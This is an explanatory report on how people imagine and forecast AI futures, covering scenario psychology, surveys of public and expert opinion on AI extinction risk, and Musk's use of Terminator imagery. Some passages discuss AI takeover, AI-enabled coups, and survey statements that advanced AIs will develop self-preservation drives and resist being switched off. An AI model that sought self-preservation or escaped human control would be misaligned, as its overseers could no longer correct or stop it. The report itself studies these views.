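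Some versions of the doom story would also be bad advertising for AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* names the heads of leading AI projects among the people most likely to seize power. A government that believes such a warning might restrict or take over an AI company, and Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows how quickly a government order can take a product off the market.

A critic can reply that companies may benefit from a story they didn't invent, which is true and a better claim than the original. Companies probably repeat the versions that suit them, such as those in which AI is dangerous but safe in their hands. This explains why some stories get more attention, but not why independent people believe them.

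A proven motive wouldn't show that a scenario is wrong, either. Suppose a company would warn about AI 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger were real. Its warning shouldn't change your opinion, because it is equally likely either way. Suppose instead that an employee would give up valuable shares to issue a warning 30 per cent of the time if the danger were real, but only 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. Because this warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, someone who had thought the danger 10 per cent likely should now think it 40 per cent likely.

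These numbers are invented, but they show why a speaker's motive matters most when you have to take their word for something, such as a company's unpublished test results, and much less when you can check the argument yourself. titotal found the mistakes in the *AI 2027* model by reading its code, and they would be mistakes regardless of who funded the model.

Money can still affect which scenarios people write. A company could fund ten careful studies of AI escaping human control and none of a chief executive using obedient AI to seize power. All ten might be sound, so a reader who checked them individually would not discover the bias.

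## Does imagining a future make it seem more likely?

Even a scenario writer with nothing to sell can mislead people, because every step of a story can seem convincing when the story as a whole is unlikely, as in the earlier example about British jobs in 2035. If someone explains in eight steps how AI makes everyone rich, and each step is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 17 per cent chance of coming true.

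The same arithmetic, which a critic could use against almost any detailed future, including an AI takeover, gives only the chance of one exact path. Other paths may lead to the same outcome. Suppose that whenever a step fails, there is an even chance that something else does the same job. If Congress refuses to tax AI companies' profits, for example, it might tax land. Each stage then has a 90 per cent chance of working out, and the chance of reaching the end rises from 17 per cent to about 43 per cent. Yudkowsky's comparison with losing to a chess program relies on there being many paths to the same outcome.

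Finding more paths to an outcome raises its probability only up to a limit, because the paths often share a step. Suppose every path to an AI takeover needs a system with goals that nobody intended, and there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone builds one. A takeover then can't be more than 30 per cent likely, however many paths a writer thinks of. Critics of a scenario would do better to look for a step that every version needs than to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one version.

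### The forecasters in Istanbul

Adding a condition to an event can't make it more probable. Every year in which Russia invades Poland and America breaks off relations with Moscow is also a year in which America breaks off relations with Moscow. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people's estimates follow this rule. Psychologists call violations of it the conjunction fallacy.

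In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of an event in 1983, while another estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. Earlier that year, 245 Canadian students had answered similar questions. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates, which keep a few very high guesses from dominating.

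| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | America and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30 per cent: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood somewhere in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

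The forecasters thought the invasion and the diplomatic break together were more than three times as likely as the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and that higher figure raises the estimate for the two events together. The oil result was weaker, perhaps because anyone who pictures a huge fall in oil use already thinks of high prices.

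The forecasters have a partial defence. Each saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone who hadn't thought of an invasion might also reasonably raise their estimate after reading about one. If so, the answers to the plain question were too low, because those forecasters hadn't thought of a way a break could happen. The two groups can't both have been right, but the experiment doesn't show which was closer.

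Another possible explanation is that people took the question that mentioned only the break to mean a break without an invasion. *Conjunction Fallacy* rules this out, because the people who answered that question never saw the version with the invasion. The essay advises readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

People make the same mistake when they can see both options. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that he had suffered a heart attack, or that he had suffered one and was over 55. Fifty-eight per cent wrongly chose the second. When the second option instead said that Mr F. had suffered a heart attack and a different man, Mr G., was over 55, the share of wrong answers fell to 29 per cent. The age was much more persuasive when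 it helped to explain the heart attack, as the details in a good scenario help to explain its ending.

Some psychologists think these errors come partly from how people understand words such as "probable". But Tversky and Kahneman also found them in a bet that avoided the word. Students bet on a sequence of colours appearing in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence.

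However, people make far fewer of these errors when they are asked how many men out of 100 fit each description rather than for a probability.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people underrate outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. The eight-step story about AI making everyone rich fails 83 per cent of the time, but its author might struggle to picture any of the accidents that would ruin it. This particularly affects normative scenarios, which describe one way for a plan to succeed. Tversky and Kahneman still think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of judging how likely it is.

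### Does it help just to picture it?

The Istanbul forecasters read about a cause that some of them might not have considered. The 1976 American presidential election offered a cleaner test of imagination alone, because everyone already knew that either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter could win. Before the vote, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine one of the two winning, in a study published as *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Students who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than students who imagined a Ford victory did.

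In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event made it seem more likely because people invented causes for it. Carroll asked some students to explain the result as well as imagine it, and adding the explanation made no difference. He concluded that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

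Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. In both cases, participants came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them, and imagining it also affected what they later agreed to do. Reynolds, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and co-authors list this experiment and Carroll's among six studies published between 1977 and 1983 in which imagining or explaining an outcome made it seem more likely.

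Later work has qualified this effect. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive. Most people find it hard to think of more than about eight examples, and the participants asked for twelve seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. If the same is true of imagining the future, asking people to imagine something they can barely picture could make it seem less likely.

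People also check what they imagine against what they know. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) found that people believe more strongly in an imagined event in their own future when it fits what they know about their lives. Belief is also related to how vividly and easily they imagine the event. But a student with no interest in politics could picture herself as prime minister in great detail and still not expect it to happen. A story about superintelligence is harder to check this way, because nobody has lived through anything like it.

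### When the chances add up to more than 100 per cent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades measuring the accuracy of political forecasts, had experts imagine different ways events might unfold. According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more for experts than for well-informed amateurs. The effect was also larger for scenarios about change than for those in which things stayed the same.

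The probabilities that Tetlock's experts gave to a set of alternatives often added up to well over 100 per cent. Suppose four scenarios cover everything that could happen, and an expert considers them one at a time. She gives them 50, 40, 35 and 25 per cent, which makes 150. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives about 33, 27, 23 and 17, which add up to 100. This corrects the total, but a scenario that got a high number because it was the most detailed will still have too large a share. LeCompte reports that adding detail made the experts' totals worse.

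Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but the scenarios swayed them more easily, perhaps because they are more willing to take unfamiliar possibilities seriously. When the researchers pointed out the impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative weights they had developed during the exercise. LeCompte says limited evidence suggests that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially the foxes'.

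The instructions that come with a scenario may affect whether imagining it makes it seem more likely. In a forecasting tournament that Tetlock later helped to run, some participants received less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. The scenario training covered hidden assumptions and best and worst cases, and also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the tournament's training rare evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases. This evidence doesn't prove that scenarios improve forecasts by themselves, because the scenario training also taught people to avoid the mistakes Tetlock had found.

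### One bias against another

Most people are too sure of their forecasts. When they give a range they are 90 per cent certain contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it much more than one time in ten. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a specialist in scenario planning, published two experiments on how scenarios affect these ranges and two on whether people's beliefs are consistent with one another. He concluded that scenarios seem to help by offsetting one bias, such as overconfidence, with another, such as the conjunction fallacy.

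Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that British unemployment in 2035 will be between 4 and 7 per cent. She then reads one scenario in which AI replaces most office workers and another in which an ageing population leaves employers short of staff. Reading them makes both seem more likely to her than they should, so she widens her range to between 2 and 15 per cent. Although she widened it for a poor reason, the new range may be better if the old one was much too narrow.

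This works only if the two errors are about the same size, and scenarios can easily make a range too wide. The official also needs scenarios with different outcomes, because a single detailed account such as *AI 2027* might raise her estimate of one outcome with nothing to offset the increase.

The benefit is not reliable among experts making real decisions either. Phadnis (2014) reports three field studies in which experts used scenarios to evaluate long-term investments in American transport infrastructure. Using several scenarios had no uniform effect on their judgement. A government therefore can't assume that reading five contrasting futures will make its officials suitably cautious. It would need to compare their estimates from before and after they read them.

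### Sixty students and the Terminator

None of those experiments was about AI. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied how young Hungarians imagine AI and what they expect from it. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. The researchers excluded students of science and technology and anyone who worked in computing.

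Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good future with AI and robots, without worrying about whether either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students thought would really happen.

The students imagined bad futures easily, and often drew on films. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one who simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Many first pictured a scene from *The Terminator*. One described people running from robots while everything burned, then a robot dictatorship in which the survivors lived in small communities.

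The good futures were generally much less detailed. Students hoped for better healthcare and education, or robots that would cook and wash the dishes. One student's vision was essentially a smart home with voice controls. Some described a good future in detail, but very few could think of a film that helped them imagine one. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to imagine, and a smaller group said the good one was. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

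The two kinds of future also assumed very different amounts of change. In the bad ones, superintelligent machines overthrew civilisation, usually a century or two from now, while in the good ones, slightly better household gadgets made life easier. A student who compared the two might conclude that more capable AI is always worse.

Students didn't have to watch science fiction to know its plots. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked the genre, but 50 mentioned it without being asked. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, and seven of them mentioned it anyway.

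Most of these students did not expect a machine uprising, even though it was the easiest future to picture, so people don't simply expect whatever they can most easily imagine. Most thought the films greatly exaggerated problems that might be real, and they considered moderately good futures more achievable than extreme bad ones. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, while six called it entirely unrealistic.

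The students may have discounted the vivid images because they knew the images came from films. One said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* came to mind first, but that on reflection she didn't expect anything like them. Several pointed out that films need conflict to attract an audience. This would fit the 1991 experiments on assertiveness, in which ease of recall stopped influencing people once they had another explanation for it. Readers of a realistic scenario with dates and graphs don't have such an obvious reason to doubt it.

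But the interviews don't prove that the films had no effect on expectations. They included no comparison group that had grown up without *The Terminator*, and such a group might have thought an uprising even less likely. The films had the opposite effect on a few students, who found them so negative that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, which is close to Kelsey Piper's complaint about *The Terminator*.

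Students in the second wave relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Students in the first wave had often doubted that AI could be truly creative, but that view had almost disappeared by the second. Experience with real AI is a plausible explanation for these changes, but the waves involved different people, and news coverage had also changed a lot.

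Vicsek and Pinter say their results don't apply statistically to people in general, because they studied only a small sample of educated young people in one city. Older people may have seen fewer dystopian films and also be more afraid of AI. The questions might also have prompted some of the film references, since they asked about robots as well as AI, and most people have seen far more robots on screen than in real life.

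### Do films change opinions?

Showing that films change people's minds takes an experiment, or at least a very careful comparison. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* cites a public opinion study from the University of Texas at Austin as evidence that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI. But people choose what to watch, and someone who already fears AI may be more likely to watch films about it or to remember them.

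A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly varying what respondents see or which questions they answer first. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published one in 2018 on "killer robots", weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. The paper's title includes the question "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?" and the answer "Yes and No", so the experiment doesn't support a simple claim that films frighten the public into opposing a technology.

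Opinions about weapons also differ from expectations about the future. A film might convince someone that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons without making them think a robot uprising is more likely. To find out whether *The Terminator* has distorted the public's view of the odds, researchers would have to ask people how likely they think an uprising is.

Expectations can also affect how people use AI today. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people's beliefs about a chatbot influenced how it behaved towards them. Those who expected it to be manipulative tended to have hostile conversations, because the chatbot responded to how they treated it. Believing a story about hostile AI can therefore make it slightly more true, although an unpleasant conversation is far less serious than the machine takeover in the Terminator story.

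### Writing better futures

Some organisations are trying to supply the detailed good futures that the students lacked. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies, ran a worldbuilding contest for stories about a plausible and positive 2045 in which humanity had avoided major crises. One entry described a central AI that shares out goods fairly, and another described digital nations without physical borders. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on futures, told Scientific American that people can't steer towards a good future if they aren't imagining one.

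The institute also helped set up a television scriptwriting contest. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally and the first murder in a generation shakes the residents. The institute has been developing a free worldbuilding course and maps of the decisions that could lead to different AI futures.

Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group writes a scenario by working backwards from the future it wants. In one exercise, AI experts imagined AI closely tied to justice, nature and people's well-being. But Vicsek and Pinter worry that wealthy people in rich countries will write most of the stories about good futures, or that technology companies will use them to promote their own plans. They want several competing visions, with poorer and less powerful groups helping to write them.

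It is still unclear whether any of this works. Scientific American describes the contests' aims and winning entries but reports no measured effect on what people imagine or expect. Researchers could test the idea much as they test campaign messages about AI, by randomly assigning people to read a detailed description of a good future, a detailed description of a bad one or something unrelated. A few weeks later, they could ask everyone to describe a good future with AI and estimate how likely it is.

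Richer descriptions would suggest that the contests can narrow the imagination gap. Higher estimates would be less welcome, because a made-up story about 2045 contains no new evidence about whether that future will happen. Carroll's and Tetlock's results suggest that the estimates would rise anyway, so the researchers might also test whether asking readers how the good future could fail lowers their estimates again.

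## Which futures do people expect, and why do experts disagree?

The students in Budapest could easily picture a machine uprising, but most of them didn't expect one. Larger surveys give a better idea of how many people expect each future, though the answers depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and how they word the questions.

### Eight futures put to the British public

For their 2019 paper, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. They weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents who had heard of AI rated each future from 1 to 10, once for how concerned or excited it made them and once for how likely it was. In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as "excited" or "likely", and scores of 1 to 3 count as "concerned" or "unlikely".

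| What AI might do | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
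| Let people live forever | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Make people more machine than human | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Six of the eight futures worried more people than they excited, including two that the researchers had classed as hopes. But the one people thought most likely was mild and pleasant.

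The wording makes it hard to compare the hopes with the fears. Living forever is a far bolder claim than having an easier life, and more people would probably have expected AI to cure most cancers. The statement that stands for an uprising like the one in *The Terminator* mentions only computers more powerful than people, so some of the 30 per cent who thought it likely may have expected the computers to stay obedient.

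Almost 62 per cent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. Asked why, one wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

### Is the public becoming more afraid?

In 2016 the British Science Association found that 36 per cent of the British public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60 per cent expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years (Robohub, *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings*, 2016). In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* reported that about two-thirds of respondents in an American poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

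The polls covered different countries and used different questions, so they don't establish that fear nearly doubled. The American poll also followed a series of public warnings from people in the industry. And respondents may have meant different things by "moderate", from a 2 per cent chance of extinction, which is high for something so terrible, to a 40 per cent chance.

Questions about AI in general also obscure what people think of its specific uses. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), research typically treats AI as a single thing and neglects these uses. Someone may want AI to read cancer scans but not to decide who gets welfare benefits, and a question about "AI" forces both opinions into one vague answer.

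### The future in which AI disappoints

Workshops give people more time to explain their views. The Government Office for Science had a research company, Thinks, present its 2023 scenarios to 32 people in three places. The participants were chosen for their varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, and each attended one workshop in person and another online.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Did participants find it plausible? | Main reaction |
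|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Anyone can use very capable but unreliable AI, and accidents and misuse do serious harm | Largely; some thought it was already starting | Frightening and chaotic |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms' systems automate jobs, and the public turns against them | Yes; they called it inevitable | Owners would gain more than the public |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems spread, including tools for crime | Somewhat, if the government regulates badly | Fraud would be hard to police |
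| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very capable AI spreads fast, and nobody can test one system fully | They disagreed | Fear of the unknown |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | They disagreed | Their favourite |

Participants liked the AI Disappoints scenario because it avoided the dangers of the other four. One said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here." Some found it realistic because earlier technologies had failed to live up to their hype. Others thought society would keep pushing for the next big thing.

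Besides fearing job losses, they couldn't see how an economy would grow if unemployed people had no money to spend, which is the central problem in the Citrini scenario. They wanted the government to tax companies' gains from AI and use the money to retrain people.

The preference for disappointing AI doesn't mean that these people wanted AI to fail. The facilitators told them that the set had no largely benign futures, so they were choosing between four troubled futures and a dull one. Many hoped for medical advances, and some would have relaxed the safeguards in AI Disappoints a little to get more out of the technology. They might well have chosen a future with both new cures and strong safeguards if the set had included one. Thirty-two people are also too few to represent British opinion, and the office says it ran the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked.

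### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish AI research. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results.

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very large numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 26 per cent of researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

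The median had doubled from 5 per cent in 2023, but this may reflect only a small shift in opinion. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their answers. Across the three versions, 51 per cent of researchers gave 10 per cent or more. If two in every hundred had said 5 instead, fewer than half would have reached 10. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

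Many of these researchers expect AI to turn out well but still think disaster is possible. In the 2023 round, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48 per cent of those optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

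The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate panel of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median member expects AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". The members differ widely on particulars. In 2025 a quarter of them gave at least an 81 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard maths problems, while another quarter gave 30 per cent or less.

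The institute also offered the panel three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, but no "none of these" option. Anyone who expects even less progress than the slow scenario will therefore appear to expect the slow scenario.

### A different question, a different century

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2098.

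The survey's answers about tasks and occupations are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers differ by 56 years, but suspects that the definitions and wording play a part. Perhaps people picture a computer when they think about "tasks" and a nurse or a judge when they think about "occupations". Writers can quote the same survey to argue that AGI is imminent or that it is distant.

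The extinction estimates are steadier across versions of the question. AI Impacts assigns these versions to respondents at random, according to its *FAQ*, and one asks only about the next hundred years. In 2023 the median answer to each version was either 5 or 10 per cent.

Sampling can matter even more than wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper about an audience at Harvard University, used a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer before the event fell between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers. People who go to a talk about AI risk are more likely to be worried already. But self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the organisers changed the question slightly and asked it more than two years later.

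AI Impacts, by contrast, probably surveyed too few staff from the companies that build the most advanced systems. It invited people who had published at leading AI venues, where those companies now publish less. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers it contacted replied. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may know something the others don't. People who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies.

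### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Researchers would still disagree widely even if surveys had better samples. To find the beliefs behind this disagreement, Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Their beliefs tended to cluster into two views. In one, AI is a controllable tool, warnings of catastrophe are overstated and people can switch off a system that misbehaves. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

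The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with each of five statements, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
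| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hardly differ on whether AI will try to preserve itself, but they differ much more on whether people could switch it off anyway. This suggests that the main dispute is about human control, and that critics who argue over whether machines can want things may be missing it.

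The evidence is thin, however. All the averages for safety researchers are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. About 10 per cent of the people Field contacted took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

Some experts also hold beliefs from both groups. If 43 per cent think people overstate the risks and 77 per cent think researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent must think both. These views are compatible, because someone can believe that extinction is much less likely than Yudkowsky says and still want engineers to work on preventing it.

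### Twenty-two people who failed to agree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts disagree because they haven't listened to each other. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the sceptics' figure at 0.12 per cent. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. Both groups saw a lot of new information and arguments but barely changed their estimates. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that ignorance of the other side's case couldn't explain the gap.

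Part of the disagreement is about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Suppose one of them puts that chance at 30 per cent. If the danger were the same every year, the chance of catastrophe before 2100 would be a little under 3 per cent. To put it at 0.12 per cent, the sceptic has to believe that nearly all of the danger comes later, so that people have generations to prepare. Somebody who expects an intelligence explosion in the next decade can't assume there will be that much time.

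Moderate disagreements on several questions can also compound into a large one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom), into four components. Suppose a catastrophe requires four events, such as someone building superintelligence and people failing to control it. A person who gives each event a 67 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up with a p(doom) of 20 per cent. A person who gives each 19 per cent ends up at about 0.13 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of three or four for each event, but by a factor of about 150 for p(doom).

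This could also explain why debate achieved so little. If an argument persuades the sceptic to double one of the four figures to 38 per cent, the total rises only to about a quarter of 1 per cent. The sceptic has changed their mind substantially about something important, but anyone who looks only at the total will barely notice.

The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them is much wider than between two typical experts. The groups also differed in profession, so the study can't separate the effect of knowing a lot about AI from the effect of experience in forecasting, where predictions of dramatic change are usually wrong.

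### Optimists and pessimists aren't at opposite ends of a line

Morris (2026), in *VET*, describes opinions on AI along three dimensions, whereas newspapers often arrange them on a single scale from gloomy to hopeful. Valence is whether someone sees AI as good or bad, effectiveness is how well they think it works, and trajectory is how fast they expect it to improve, spread and affect society. Morris uses these dimensions to compare four common views in the American media.

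| View | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Hype and Doom agree on two of the three dimensions. Amodei and Yudkowsky both expect extremely capable AI, perhaps soon, so evidence of rapid progress makes both of their stories more plausible. Doom and Denial are both negative but share little else. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whom Morris places under Denial, think the technology doesn't work and that companies are forcing it on people who will suffer for it. A poll that asked only whether people felt worried about AI would group them with Yudkowsky.

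Researchers disagree even about how capable AI is today. The website Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22 per cent said AGI already existed, while 52 per cent thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. The online poll was small, but it shows why two people can look at the same systems and find different futures plausible.

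Morris built her framework from published arguments and didn't test it on survey answers. She treats each view as an exaggeration, including Normalcy, which she thinks understates how fast AI is advancing. Her dimensions leave out control, which matters most in Field's results. Yudkowsky's takeover and the coup scenario from Davidson and his colleagues would therefore both count as Doom, although AI obeys its owner only in the coup scenario.

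### Do assumptions cause expectations?

This suggests that people's assumptions shape which futures they find plausible, but most of the evidence is correlational. In Field's survey, 15 per cent of people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with the idea. Field suspects that many sceptics haven't read the research, but *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats this suspicion as an established cause of their scepticism.

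The same pattern would appear if people who were already worried sought out research on controlling AI, or if joining a safety team both taught people the vocabulary and made them worry. Some of the links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

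Field ran a small experiment in which he gave people one of four short texts at random, three with warnings about AI or other technologies and one ordinary news article, and asked for their opinions before and after. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, reading the arguments should have reduced it more. But only 87 people continued past the reading, which took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

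*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers better evidence that forecasts depend on their assumptions. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming the world carried on as usual, they put 18 of the risks above 10 per cent. Assuming people took practical steps to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10 per cent, including unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power.

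The same experts answered both times, so differences in personality or profession can't explain the change. But they were accepting an assumption for the sake of argument, which is easier than giving up one they believe. Researchers could combine this method with the adversarial collaboration by asking sceptics and worried experts to suppose, for example, that AI will outperform people at everything by 2035. If their estimates of the risk of catastrophe then moved much closer together, the original disagreement would have been largely about how fast AI will advance. If the gap didn't narrow, something else would have to explain it, perhaps their beliefs about control.

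## How are the two stories used in public debate, and with what effect?

Politicians and executives seldom explain what they assume about control of AI or the speed of its development, because naming a film is quicker. They use the Terminator and abundance stories to warn people, dismiss warnings, promise prosperity and win support, and some switch between the two.

### Musk's two films

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and later sued it for becoming a profit-seeking business. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that on 28 April 2026, his first day of testimony, Musk used *The Terminator* to illustrate the bad outcome of AI and *Star Trek* to illustrate the good one. "We don't want to have a Terminator outcome," he told the court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*.

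Musk also gave the danger as his reason for funding OpenAI. He said he had wanted a counterweight to Google, which then had all the money, computers and talent in AI, according to WTOP News' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* puts his contribution at about $40 million. If his account is right, fear of a Terminator outcome raised a lot of money for OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers say he sued to help xAI, the rival company he launched in 2023.

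Two days later the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told both sides to leave the dangers of AI out of the case. She pointed out that Musk is building a company in the same field despite the risks he describes (WTOP News, *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial*, 2026). This is a reason to question his consistency, but not to doubt the risks.

Musk told the abundance story in a 2026 interview with The Economist. According to an opinion article in Mint, he suggested that AI and humanoid robots could produce so much by 2036 that money would hardly matter, and that humans might lose control within a decade. His good future is therefore closer to Banks's Culture than to *Star Trek*, where people still give the orders, and it depends on the machines being friendly.

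### Pictures of killer robots

A film that helps people imagine a danger can also make the danger look silly. The Future of Life Institute had this problem early on, when newspapers illustrated its warnings about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

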